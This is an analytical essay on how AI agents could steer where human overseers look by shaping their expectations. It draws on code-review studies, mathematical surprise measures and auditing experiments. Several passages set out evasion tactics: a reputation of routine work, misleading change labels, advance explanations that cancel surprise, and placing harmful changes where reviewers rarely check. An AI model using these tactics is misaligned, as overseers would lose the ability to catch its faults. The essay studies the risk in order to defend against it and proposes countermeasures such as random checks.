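# Expectation management as a way for AI systems to steer where human overseers look

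## How people oversee AI systems, and why they cannot check everything

Human overseers of artificial intelligence (AI) watch what a system does and step in when it goes wrong. AI systems produce more output than overseers have time to check, so overseers examine only some of it, and they often notice what differs from their expectations. Expectation management is when an AI system changes what its overseers expect, and thereby changes which of its outputs they examine or how closely. Whether this could happen depends first on how people oversee these systems in practice.

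### Assistants, agents and their overseers

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT in its ordinary use, answers a person's requests one at a time, and the person sees each answer. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little human input. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe how agents are usually built. A large language model, the same kind of system that produces an assistant's answers, turns the goal into a plan, and an action layer carries out the plan by running code, editing files, browsing websites or calling other software. The user gives the agent considerable discretion as well as the work, since the agent decides how to pursue the goal and may revise its plan when it meets an error.

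*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system, and divides it into monitoring and intervening. Users do much of this work, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report or a developer reads an agent's code before adding it to a product. Engineers watch how a system behaves over weeks and many tasks, and compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. Outside auditors are a newer group, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to giving independent evaluators access from inside the company (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*).

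Raters check earlier, while a company is still training the system. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the company shows a rater two answers to the same request and asks which is better. It uses many such choices to build a second model that predicts how much a rater would approve of any given answer. It then repeatedly adjusts the system toward answers with high predicted approval. Companies also train agents on automatic signals, such as whether a program passes its tests. But when the signal comes from human approval, training does not penalize the system for flaws the rater missed.

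### Selection and reading

A competent reviewer with enough time could understand most individual changes an agent makes to a program, but there are too many to check them all. Passi and Singh note that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that review capacity does not grow when a fleet of agents produces more code, so automated monitoring has to direct human attention to the cases that need judgement.

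Thorough checking also takes a lot of time. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which an auditor questions the people responsible for a piece of AI research to find out whether they understand what they have built. They must answer without AI help. For a trial of 22 audits, Bodkin and colleagues plan for about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit.

Scrutiny, the time and care an overseer gives to an output, has two stages. Selection is deciding which outputs to open. Reading is how closely, and with what assumptions, the overseer examines the ones they open. Either stage can fail on its own. An overseer can miss a fault because they never opened the output, however carefully they read others, or because they opened it and only skimmed.

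Bodkin and colleagues measured something close to each stage in the records of GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Their sample covers 2,135 public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents came into wide use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Over that time the number of accepted changes rose from about 54,000 a quarter to about 162,000, partly because more projects became active. They counted a change as reviewed if at least one person other than its author filed a formal review within eight weeks. As a rough measure of reading, they counted the comments that human reviewers attached to particular lines. They also looked for traces of AI tools, such as the signature that some coding agents add to their work, and found them in 17% of submitted changes by the last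 quarter, which is a minimum because a lot of AI-written code carries no trace.

| Kind of change | Share reviewed, early 2024 | Share reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 reviewed lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 reviewed lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Trace of AI | no such changes | 71% | no such changes | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | about 50% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

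Reviewers still opened nearly four in five changes without traces of AI, but they read them less closely, and their comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate. For changes with traces of AI, the rate was 36% of that same baseline. Longer changes explain a good part of the decline. The paper's totals imply that the average reviewed change without AI traces grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while the average number of comments on it fell from roughly 1.45 to 1.1.

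By contrast, selection itself seems to have broken down for the high-volume accounts, the 42 that had 300 or more changes accepted in at least one quarter. Bodkin and colleagues did not check how much these accounts use AI. The accounts' review rate fell from about half to a fifth across the whole sample, but it was still 44% in June 2026 in the 332 projects that were active in every quarter. Much of the drop therefore comes from projects that were not active throughout.

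Comments are an imperfect measure of reading, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong may leave none. The line count also includes automatically generated files. The figures suggest that human attention has been spread more thinly over more code, but the study did not measure whether an AI system had influenced which changes people opened or what they assumed when they did.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from the summer of 2025 with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at a single technology company. Most of them rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and checked the plan instead of the code. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes for anything that looked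 wrong. They looked more closely when tests failed or the agent ran for an unusually long time. One developer did read and approve every line, because colleagues relied on that knowledge to make decisions. These are self-reports from people who mostly gave their agents small tasks, and they describe shortcuts taken under pressure. Still, the agent had produced several of the things that developers checked instead of the code, including the plan, the summary and sometimes the tests.

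### Management by exception

People were looking mainly at what stands out long before AI. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1903) called this the "exception principle" in *Shop Management*, his treatise on running factories. He described a manager swamped by letters and reports who initials every one and believes that this keeps him in close touch with the business. Under the exception principle, the manager receives only condensed reports that compare results. An assistant first goes through them and points out every departure from past averages or set standards, including the especially good ones. The manager can then get a full view of the factory in a few minutes.

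The method needs an average or a standard to judge results against, and someone to mark the exceptions. Taylor let the workers under supervision do little of this. They wrote their own time cards, which supplied the raw figures, but observers with stopwatches worked out how long each job should take, and someone who worked for the manager picked out the exceptions.

Software engineers now apply the same idea to fleets of agents. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, ranks ways of working with coding agents on a scale from 0 to 5, with "managed-by-exception orchestration" at the top. At that level, a manager agent starts when a new task arrives, assigns the work to other agents, checks what they produce and retries what fails. A person hears about a case only when it meets preset conditions. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, described a similar stage in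 July 2026, in which people "monitor by exception" while hundreds to thousands of agents run. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as placing Anthropic one step short of it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automated check now reviews each action on most individual and team plans. The check replaces permission requests that users had approved 97% of the time. The system now contacts the user mainly when the check has blocked an action and the agent has found no safer alternative.

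In these arrangements, software does the work of Taylor's assistant. It can be separate from the software under review, as with the classifier that does the checking in Claude Code. The baseline departs further from Taylor's design, because much of what an overseer knows about an agent's normal work comes from the agent's own past results and its reports on them, not from an observer with a stopwatch. Osmani warns of "summary substitution", in which the agent's summary replaces the review, and recommends giving the reviewer the code changes, test results and logs along with the summary.

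### The argument in four premises

These practices suggest a way in which an AI system could affect its own oversight. The argument runs as follows.

1. Overseers choose what to examine largely by what departs from their expectations.
2. A system's own record and reports help to form those expectations.
3. A system can come to act on those expectations in ways that draw scrutiny away from some of its outputs.
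4. Overseers do not correct for this.

If all four hold, the system partly decides what its overseers examine.

Suppose an agent submits forty code changes a day and a developer has time to read ten carefully. The developer picks the changes that failed tests, touch sensitive parts of the program, or have summaries that mention something odd. After the agent has done sound work for some weeks, a change labeled "routine tidying" looks like dozens of earlier ones, and the developer lets it through. If that change also removes a security check, the developer will probably miss it. Even if the developer opened the change, the label might make the removal harder to notice, because a reader who expects tidying tends to look for that.

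The first two premises alone give the system some influence over what gets checked, which need not be sinister. A dependable human colleague earns lighter checks in the same way and usually deserves them. The worry starts with the claim that a system comes to act on what its overseers expect. The claim doesn't specify how this happens. The system might reason about its reviewers and plan around them, or training might favour habits that happen to attract fewer checks, without any planning by the system.

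The last premise is the one overseers can most directly make false, because it is about people. An auditor can take back some control over where to look by picking some items at random, or by writing down a judgement before opening the system's report.

Many oversight failures do not involve expectation management. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the state in which agents produce more output than humans can review, and lists among its mechanisms over-trust in automated results and fatigue from repeated approval requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI systems weakens the mental capacities that reliable oversight requires. All of this can happen without the system doing anything to bring it about. A reviewer may also miss a fault because of fatigue, or approve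 bad work after being persuaded by a false statement, but neither is evidence of expectation management. To provide that evidence, a study would have to show that a system's conduct changed what overseers expected, and that they examined different outputs, or examined them less closely, as a result.

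## What surprise means, and when it is a good guide to what to check

Surprise-triggered review means examining mainly outputs that depart from expectation. How well it works depends on what counts as a departure. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions of surprise and sorts them into three groups by how they use the observer's beliefs. The argument here needs only one measure from each group.

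### Three measures

Surprisal measures how improbable an observation was. If an overseer gave an outcome the probability *p*, its surprisal is −log₂ *p* bits. An outcome with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits.

The second measure is deviation beyond a threshold. The overseer predicts a value, measures how far the actual value is from it, and looks into anything past a set distance. If an agent's code changes are usually about 200 lines long, the overseer might open any change that differs from that by more than 100 lines. Financial auditors use such thresholds when they compare a company's figures with their own estimates. Deviation and surprisal often pick out the same outputs. For instance, when the overseer's predictions follow a bell curve of fixed width, a value further from the prediction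 always has a higher surprisal.

Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes the observer's mind. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start with an observer who assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses about the world. After an observation, the observer updates these probabilities with Bayes' theorem. Bayesian surprise is the divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones:

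S = Σ P(M|D) × log₂ [ P(M|D) / P(M) ]

Here M is a hypothesis, D is the observation, P(M) is the hypothesis's old probability and P(M|D) is its new one. To calculate the surprise, we take the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability for each hypothesis, then average the results, weighted by the new probabilities. If the observation changes none of the probabilities, the surprise is zero.

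Suppose an overseer thinks that an agent is careful with probability 0.95 and careless with probability 0.05. The agent then rewrites a file that its task did not mention. The overseer believes that a careful agent would do this in 1% of tasks and a careless one in 19%. The change is therefore 19 times as likely to come from a careless agent, which exactly cancels the 19-to-1 odds the overseer started with, and each hypothesis now has a probability of 0.5. The Bayesian surprise is

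0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.05) ≈ −0.46 + 1.66 = 1.2 bits.

Modirshanechi and colleagues take the divergence in the opposite direction, from old beliefs to new, which gives 0.71 bits. The surprisal of the same change is 5.7 bits, because the overseer had given that change an overall probability of 1.9%.

An event can have very high surprisal without changing the observer's beliefs at all. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, repeat a standard example, a television screen showing static. Each frame is one of an enormous number of equally likely patterns, so its surprisal is very high. But a viewer soon learns to expect static, and after that no frame changes what the viewer believes. Similarly, an overseer learns nothing about an agent from a log full of randomly generated identifiers, even though every line is improbable.

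Surprisal and Bayesian surprise can also move in opposite directions as an overseer grows more confident. If the overseer had started out 99% sure that the agent was careful, the surprisal of the same unrequested rewrite would have been 6.4 bits instead of 5.7, but its Bayesian surprise would have fallen from 1.2 bits to about 0.45. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) calls this kind of resistance to changing one's mind "posterior stubbornness" and counts it as a basic limitation of the Bayesian measure. The more confident overseer would be more inclined to open this change if they choose what to check by how improbable it is, but less inclined if they choose by how much it shifts their opinion of the agent.

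It isn't clear whether Bayesian surprise or surprisal better describes a human reviewer's surprise. *An event-related potentials account of brain predictive coding* cites earlier studies that linked them to two different electrical responses in the brain, and its own measure of surprise correlated with both.

### Does surprise draw attention?

Itti and Baldi tested whether people look at what is surprising by tracking the eyes of eight adults as they watched video. The 50 clips lasted just over 25 minutes in total and included crowded street scenes, video games and television broadcasts. Four people watched each clip, and the eight viewers made 10,192 rapid shifts of gaze in all. For each shift, the researchers compared the place where the eye landed with places chosen at random, using six computed measures of what was on the screen, including local detail, motion, visual salience and Bayesian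 surprise.

Surprise predicted the viewers' gaze best. It scored nearly 20% higher than salience, the next best measure, and 60% higher than the best of the measures that ignored change over time. The viewers made 72% of their eye movements to places that were more surprising than average. The figure was 84% where all four viewers looked at the same place.

This is good evidence that surprise attracts the eye, but the experiment was very different from code review. It measured surprise in small patches of the image, such as a sudden change in colour or movement, and ignored anything the viewers knew or believed about the scene. The viewers also had no faults to find, and nobody tried to shape what they expected. The result therefore supports the first premise of the argument only in a general way, and the interviews with developers who looked harder when tests failed are more relevant.

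Attention may not keep rising with surprise. In *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022) found that rhesus monkeys attended most to moderately surprising events. The paper also describes a similar pattern in humans, including infants. The study did not involve reviewing, but if reviewers behave the same way, they might pass over some of the strangest outputs because they can't make sense of them.

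### Surprise, salience, novelty and risk

Visual salience is how much something stands out from its surroundings. Itti and Baldi give the example of a light that blinks continually against a still background. The light keeps standing out, but it is surprising only for a moment. Similarly, a red warning banner that appears on every change an agent submits still stands out long after reviewers have stopped learning anything from it.

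Barto and colleagues explain that something is novel if the observer has no record of meeting it before, and surprising if the observer expected something else. They mention a driver who finds the car door locked after apparently pressing the unlock button. The driver is surprised, even though a locked door is familiar. Similarly, a reviewer who has often seen agents delete test files would still be surprised if an agent told to correct spelling did it. Barto and colleagues think that novel things are often, perhaps always, surprising. Advance notice can weaken that link, because a developer who has read that the agent will use an unfamiliar software library today has little reason to be surprised when it does.

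For an overseer, the most important distinction is between surprise and risk. Risk depends on how likely an output is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, but none of the three formulas for surprise includes harm. Suppose an agent updates a company's website every night, using a password that gives it full control of the customer database. One mistake could destroy years of records, but the overseer expects the log entry after seeing it every night for months. If the agent then starts naming its temporary files after birds, the change is surprising but harmless. An overseer who ranks the night's outputs by surprise would check the file names first and might never get to the database.

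Dangers do become familiar in this way. Pieces of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank on launch after launch, although the original design rules forbade it. As one shuttle after another landed safely, the damage stopped surprising managers and they came to treat it as a maintenance matter, though the danger was as great as before. In 2003 a piece of foam broke a hole in *Columbia*'s wing during launch, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return. This was not expectation management, because foam cannot act to shape what people expect.

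### How well surprise finds faults

*On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) tested surprisal as a guide to where software faults are, using 8,296 bug fixes from ten open-source projects. A simple statistical language model, far weaker than today's systems, estimated how predictable each piece of code was, given the rest of the project and the surrounding file. Each line's score was the average surprisal of its words and symbols.

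Lines that programmers later corrected scored higher, by 1.67 to 1.80 bits in the smallest fixes and by about 0.8 bits across all fixes. The researchers then calculated how many bugs a reader would reach by inspecting the highest-scoring lines first. Over the first 5% of lines, this order did only 17% better than a random one. When they compared each line with others of its type, such as loops or declarations, and accounted for how often that type had contained bugs before, it did more than twice as well as random. No human reviewers took part, so the study did not test whether people following the ranking would have noticed the bugs.

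Both kinds of error occurred. In one case, a programmer had copied a line from elsewhere and forgotten to change a variable name. The model had already processed that line in other places, so the mistake was more predictable than the correction, by 5.75 bits. In another case, a harmless new line for recording events got a high surprise score only because nothing like it had appeared in the project before. The copied line is more troubling for oversight. It escaped because the code under inspection had accidentally helped set the standard for what was normal.

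### What an explanation does to surprise

An agent can also affect the standard by describing its work in advance. In the earlier example, the overseer was 95% sure that the agent was careful. Now the agent reports, before rewriting the extra file, that a supplier has changed its data format and that anyone doing this task would have to rewrite the file. If the overseer accepts this, a careful agent and a careless one are equally likely to make the rewrite, so seeing it leaves the probabilities at 0.95 and 0.05. Both ratios in the formula then equal 1, and the Bayesian surprise is zero.

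The calculation comes out the same whether the report is true or false, because it depends only on what the overseer believes. The overseer avoids a false alarm if the report is true, but loses a good reason to doubt the agent if it is false. A more careful overseer would also ask how often a careless agent would offer such an explanation. If careless agents offer it more often than careful ones, the explanation and the change together should still lower the overseer's confidence somewhat.

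There is some evidence that explaining an event makes it feel less surprising. In *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do*, Foster and Keane (2013) gave 40 students short stories with unexpected endings, such as a swimmer who dries herself and finds that her skin has turned turquoise. Half the students had to suggest why the ending might have happened, and the others answered simple questions about the story. Those who explained the ending rated their surprise at 4.40 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.27 for the others. The effect appeared again in a second experiment with 60 students.

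The students, though, made up their own explanations after reading the ending. A reviewer would get an agent's advance account from the agent, before seeing the result, which might make the effect stronger or weaker. The experiments also measured how surprised people said they were, not what they would check next. They make the mechanism plausible but don't show that an AI system can use it to steer a reviewer.

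### A thousand outputs

To see the effect on oversight, suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them faulty, and the overseer has time to open 50. For simplicity, suppose also that the overseer recognises any fault in an output they open, so they miss only the faults in outputs they don't open.

If the faults stand out, the 50 most surprising outputs might include 15 of the 20. The other 35 are false alarms, but the overseer still finds far more faults than by checking 50 outputs at random, which would contain only one on average. If the faulty outputs have come to look as ordinary as the sound ones, because the overseer has seen many like them or has accepted an explanation for them, surprise no longer indicates where the faults are, and the overseer catches about one. If half of the faults still stand out, the overseer catches about eight.

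Checking the most surprising outputs can work worse than checking at random. If the faulty outputs look more ordinary than the average sound one, all 50 checks go to harmless oddities and the overseer catches none of the faults.

The figure of 15 is an illustration, and it is probably too high for code. Fifty outputs out of a thousand is 5%, the same share that Ray and colleagues considered, and their best ranking did a little more than twice as well as chance. With a similar advantage, overseers here would find about two faults instead of 15. They should do better if they also know which tests failed, or which parts of a program are sensitive, than if they rank lines by surprisal alone.

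The bad case also misleads the overseer, who used to find 15 faults in a batch and now finds one. They would see the same drop if the agent had improved and was making only one or two mistakes per thousand outputs, or if it was making as many mistakes as ever but the mistakes had stopped looking strange. With surprise-triggered review, the overseer can't tell which has happened, because they rarely open the outputs that would show it.

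The agent's explanations can help the overseer if they are true and apply only to the 35 false alarms. They then free up places on the list, and the overseer may find more than 15 faults. But the overseer needs some way other than the agent's word to establish that they are true. Surprise is therefore an efficient guide only while overseers form their expectations independently of the party they are checking, as Taylor's managers largely did by using stopwatch observers.

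## How financial auditors decide what to examine

Financial auditing is a good test of the first premise because its standards include reviews triggered by surprising figures. A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter to people who rely on them. A large company records far more transactions than an auditor could check. One way auditors decide where to look is to predict a figure and investigate if the company's figure is too far from the prediction.

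### The steps of an analytical procedure

Auditors call this method an analytical procedure. In many countries, they follow ISA 520, one of the International Standards on Auditing. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow AS 2305, a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The two standards set out much the same steps.

The auditor starts by forming an expectation. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2305*, the auditor can base it on earlier years' accounts, budgets and forecasts, industry data, and facts from outside the accounts. To predict a landlord's rental income, for example, an auditor can multiply the number of apartments by the rent and subtract something for vacancies.

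The auditor also decides in advance how large a gap to accept without investigating, which this section calls the tolerable difference. According to the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 520* (2009), the tolerable difference should shrink as the risk of misstatement rises. The auditor then compares the company's figure with the expectation. If the gap exceeds the tolerable difference, the auditor must ask management to explain it, look for evidence relevant to the answer, and carry out other checks if needed.

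Auditors treat a figure as surprising when it differs from their prediction by more than a threshold, but they also draw a conclusion when nothing surprises them. A developer who skips an ordinary-looking code change has not checked it, whereas an auditor whose prediction matches the company's figure can count the match as evidence that the figure is right. Any influence the company has over the prediction can therefore falsely reassure the auditor as well as cause a missed check.

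The company supplies much of the material for the prediction, including its budgets and staff numbers. Both standards tell auditors to consider where their data came from. ISA 520 allows them to use analytical data that management has prepared, provided they are satisfied it did so properly. It also suggests asking whether a budget was a realistic forecast or a goal. AS 2305 warns that managers who override the company's controls can distort the relationships the auditor is analysing. It concludes that analytical procedures alone "are not well suited to detecting fraud". Software that scans every transaction for anomalies reduces the work of comparison, but the auditor still needs trustworthy data on what is normal.

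Auditors sometimes skip steps in analytical procedures. *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings* (Luippold, 2009) reviewed 19 PCAOB inspection reports on five large accounting firms from 2004 to 2007. Thirteen included concerns about analytical procedures. In some cases auditors had not set an explicit expectation or threshold, and in others they had not asked management about unusual changes.

### How a company's own figure can hide an error

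Suppose a company's true revenue for the year is $10.0 million, but its managers report $10.6 million. The auditor considers an error of $500,000 material and sets the tolerable difference at $400,000. Last year's audited revenue was $9.8 million and sales in the industry have grown by about 3%, so the auditor predicts $10.1 million. The reported figure is $500,000 above the prediction, which is more than the tolerable difference, so the auditor investigates.

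Now suppose the auditor sees the company's $10.6 million figure first and settles on a prediction halfway between it and their own estimate. The prediction is then $10.35 million, only $250,000 below the company's figure. This is within the tolerable difference, so the auditor accepts a figure that is $600,000 too high.

More generally, if the auditor gives the company's figure a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and their own independent estimate the rest, the gap is

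gap = (1 − *w*) × (company's figure − independent estimate).

If the weight is 0, the auditor sees the full $500,000 gap, and if it is 1, they see no gap, however large the misstatement. In this example, any weight above 0.2 prevents an investigation. The largest overstatement that would escape investigation rises from $500,000 to $900,000 when the weight is 0.5.

This can happen unintentionally, and the auditor may not notice that the company's figure has affected the prediction. A forecast that the company derived from the same sales records would have a similar effect but look like separate evidence. In June 2024 the PCAOB (2024) proposed to forbid auditors from basing an expectation on the company's own amount or on information derived from it, a practice known as "circular auditing". The IAASB, the board that writes the international standards, is also revising its standard. Public consultation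 on its draft, *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 520 (Revised)* (2026), runs until 15 December 2026.

### Experiments on auditors' expectations

Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates too close to a number one has already seen. In 1982 Kinney and Uecker reported an experiment in which audit seniors, the experienced staff who do much of the work on an audit, showed this tendency when reviewing a company's figures. Kinney and Uecker advised auditors to form their expectations without considering the company's recorded values. Biggs and Wild (1985), in *An Investigation of Auditor Judgment in Analytical Review*, asked practising auditors to predict values and to say how large a gap they would accept without investigating. The auditors' judgements also leaned towards the company's unaudited figures.

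Bell and Wright (1997) explain in *When Judgment Counts* that this research led the American standard-setters to specify that expectations must be "developed by the auditor".

Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013) report in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance* that in several early studies, including the two above, anchored auditors asked for additional information about as often as other auditors did. But the studies ended before the auditors received that information, so nobody knew how they would have interpreted it.

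Pike and colleagues extended this work with 59 seniors from one of the four largest accounting firms, who had about four years' experience on average. The auditors worked on a case based on a real audit, in which a manufacturer reported a gross profit of $20.0 million. This was $1 million too high because managers had not properly adjusted the standard costs in its books to match actual costs.

Thirty-one auditors saw the company's current figures before predicting its gross profit, and 28 saw them only afterwards. All then learned that their manager wanted the change in gross profit investigated. They received five possible causes, two innocent and three errors, with the results of a check on each.

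| Result | Saw the company's figures first | Saw them afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | $19.7 million | $18.1 million |
| Average distance from the reported figure | $0.8 million | $1.9 million |
| Ranked the key evidence as most relevant | 6 of 31 | 16 of 28 |
| Identified the true cause | 4 of 31 (13%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Final rating, from 1 (misstated) to 10 (reasonable) | 6.2 | 5.1 |

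If the second group's average is treated as an independent estimate, the first group's average was 85% of the way from that estimate to the company's figure. This may overstate the effect of anchoring, because the first group had seen other current figures as well as gross profit, which could have justified some of the shift. The true gross profit was about $19.0 million, slightly closer to the first group's average prediction than to the second's.

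A company's unaudited figure contains information, but accountants have disagreed about whether auditors should use it in their predictions. Wild and Biggs (1990), in *Strategic Considerations For Unaudited Account Values*, pointed out that nobody had formally shown what the consequences would be. Using the figure could make a prediction more accurate, but if the prediction contains the same error as the figure, comparing the two won't reveal it.

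All the auditors were told to investigate, so this experiment tested how they interpreted evidence rather than how they chose what to examine. Seeing the company's figures first made auditors more inclined to believe the innocent explanations. Of the auditors who recognised the key evidence, only two of six in that group identified the true cause, compared with 14 of 16 in the other group. The study supports the second premise, that the party under review helps to form the reviewer's expectations. It provides no evidence of deliberate expectation management, because nobody had tried to steer the auditors.

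A reassuring result can also make auditors less critical of the test that produced it. Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004), in *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, asked supervising seniors to check a bank's interest income with a crude calculation based on annual totals. For some, the calculation gave a gap of $146,200, well below the case's materiality threshold of $525,000. For others, the gap was $792,300. The calculation was equally crude in both cases, yet the auditors rated the strength of its evidence at 3.9 out of 7 when the gap was small and 2.9 when it was large.

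All the auditors then did a more detailed calculation, which pointed to a material misstatement. Those who had seen the small gap now rated the first test at only 2.7, and their average estimate of the chance of a misstatement rose from 11% to 48%. They could recognise a weak test, but they had little reason to look for its weaknesses when its result matched the company's figure.

Other experiments suggest that the way information is presented also influences auditors. The In Business article *Outside Auditors and the Inside Truth* describes a study by Newton, Wolfe and Fitzgerald, who asked practising auditors to estimate the costs of a fire at a fictional company. Everyone received the same range of possible total costs, but the way the company set out its own estimates influenced the auditors' answers. Expectations can also come from the audit firm's own files. *Mitigating Workpaper Default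 Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* reports an experiment in which audit staff assessed risks less accurately when their forms already contained the previous year's assessments.

### Sending auditors to the wrong accounts

Luippold tested whether a company could deliberately draw auditors away from an error. Auditors reviewed the financial records of a fictional cardboard box maker that was determined to meet analysts' profit forecasts. The records understated pay costs by about $450,000, just enough for the company to meet the forecast. Luippold had split this error between several accounts to make it harder to find.

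Some of the auditors read that the person responsible for the company's long-term assets had left and the replacement came from the factory floor and had little accounting experience. This information came from management and suggested that the asset accounts were risky. Some auditors received asset accounts with no errors, and others received accounts with two obvious errors that cancelled each other out. Combining these conditions gave four groups, including one that received neither the warning nor the extra errors.

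Luippold, Kida and colleagues (2015) reported in *Managing audits to manage earnings* that the auditors were worst at finding the pay error when the warning sent them to accounts without errors, and best when it sent them to accounts with errors. Luippold suggests that finding those errors made the auditors suspicious of the other accounts. A diversion can therefore backfire if auditors find something wrong where they were told to look.

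This experiment comes closest to expectation management of those described here. A statement from the company made other accounts look risky, so auditors expected trouble there and became less likely to find the misstatement. The statement did not make the false figures look any more normal. The researchers wrote it, so the experiment shows that the tactic can work but not how often managers use it. There is some anecdotal evidence that they do. A former manager at a technology company told Luippold about directing auditors to corrections that would raise profits when they found others that would lower them.

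Managers can also discourage scrutiny without changing what auditors expect. The University of Florida (2025) describes an experiment in which managers who were deliberately misreporting were more likely to be uncooperative, and correctly anticipated that this would deter auditors. Young auditors found the behaviour suspicious but were anxious about following up. They looked less closely even though their suspicions were correct, so social pressure explains this result better than expectation management does.

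### Hiding misstatements where auditors expect little risk

Auditors also use their expectations before they compare any figures. In risk-based auditing, they spend more time on the accounts they think are most likely to contain a misstatement. This is sensible when errors are accidental, because where they occur doesn't depend on the auditor's plan. But a manager who wants to deceive the auditor can put a misstatement in an account that the auditor considers safe.

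*Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk* (Bowlin, 2011) reports an experimental game in which some participants played auditors and others played managers. The auditors divided their resources between several accounts, which the managers could misstate. The accounts differed in how likely they were to be wrong for reasons unrelated to the managers' strategy. Auditors concentrated on the accounts where this risk was high, and managers took advantage by misstating the low-risk accounts more often.

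Bowlin then asked some of the auditors to predict what managers would expect them to check and how managers would respond. These auditors put more resources into the low-risk accounts. In the thesis version of the study, *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, the auditors increased their total effort, and almost all of the increase went to those accounts. The effect did not depend on how many resources the auditors had.

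The managers in this game did not have to change the auditors' expectations to exploit them. They only needed a good guess about where the auditors would look less. The same weakness could arise when people review an agent's code. If a developer reads only the changes to a program's payment system, an agent that has learned this could get a harmful change through by putting it elsewhere, without building a reputation or writing a misleading summary.

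### How far prompts help

Bowlin's results suggest that auditors can correct for some of this when prompted to think about the people they are auditing. In a second experiment, Glover and colleagues asked some auditors to list the weaknesses of the crude interest calculation before they used it. Those auditors rated its evidence at 3.3 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for auditors who weren't prompted. The prompt made almost no difference to students, who rated the evidence at 2.8 with it and 2.9 without. The researchers concluded that a prompt works only if people already know enough to see what is wrong with the test.

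Telling managers that auditors think strategically may also deter fraud. The University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* describes a study in which managers who learned that auditors consider how managers might manipulate the accounts or react to the audit plan saw a greater risk of getting caught and were less likely to commit fraud.

Scepticism can be too narrow, though. *Does emphasizing management bias decrease auditors' sensitivity to measurement imprecision?* reports that too much emphasis on managers' bias could lead participants to "lower their guard" when managers had weaker incentives to mislead. The concern was that they would then pay too little attention to estimates that were simply imprecise. Pike and colleagues also cite earlier research in which instructions, experience and accountability for their judgements all failed to remove the influence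 of the company's figures on auditors. The fourth premise, that overseers do not correct for such influence, is too strong as a general claim about auditors, but telling them to be careful does not reliably remove it.

### What else decides where auditors look

Auditors have several reasons to examine a figure that doesn't surprise them. One is size, because an error in a large account is more likely to be material. Auditing standards also require certain checks whatever the figures look like, such as attending a stock count when the stock is material, and they require some checks to be unpredictable. Under AS 2305, analytical procedures alone are unlikely to provide enough evidence for significant risks, so auditors also use tests of details, which examine individual transactions or balances.

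These tests often use samples. Bell and Wright describe an auditor who selects some of the transactions behind a balance, checks them against independent information, and uses the results to estimate the correct balance. The estimate can expose a false total that looked normal, if the sample includes some of the false entries and the auditor recognises them.

Analytical procedures were the main or only detailed test in about a quarter of audit areas, according to a review of audit work published in 2000 and cited by Glover and colleagues. In about a fifth of those cases, the procedures were too weak to give the assurance the auditor needed. Auditors also use them to plan their work and support other tests, so their overall influence is larger than a quarter suggests. Their role may have shrunk since the review, because a commentary by Glover, Prawitt and Drake (2014) described a growing trend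 among auditors of public companies to stop using them for large accounts such as revenue after inspectors criticised them as weak evidence.

Auditors also respond to the people who check their work. The American Accounting Association summarises an experiment in which 182 experienced auditors planned how many hours to spend on different accounts. They gave about seven more hours to trade receivables, the money that customers owe, when regulators were likely to inspect that part of the audit, even though the risk of misstatement was the same. They took time away from accounts that were less likely to be inspected, even though those accounts were more likely to be wrong.

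The first premise, that overseers choose what to examine largely by what departs from their expectations, is therefore too strong for auditors. Size, formal requirements, sampling and the prospect of inspection all lead them to check things that look normal. Their expectations still have a large effect on where they look, both when a figure differs from a prediction and when they decide in advance which accounts are risky. There is stronger evidence that a company's own figures affect how auditors interpret what they are already examining than that those figures stop them from examining it in the first place. Developers who review an agent's code may depend on surprise more than auditors do, since they often have no required checks or formal samples that make them look at ordinary changes.

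## What expectation management is, and how people practise it

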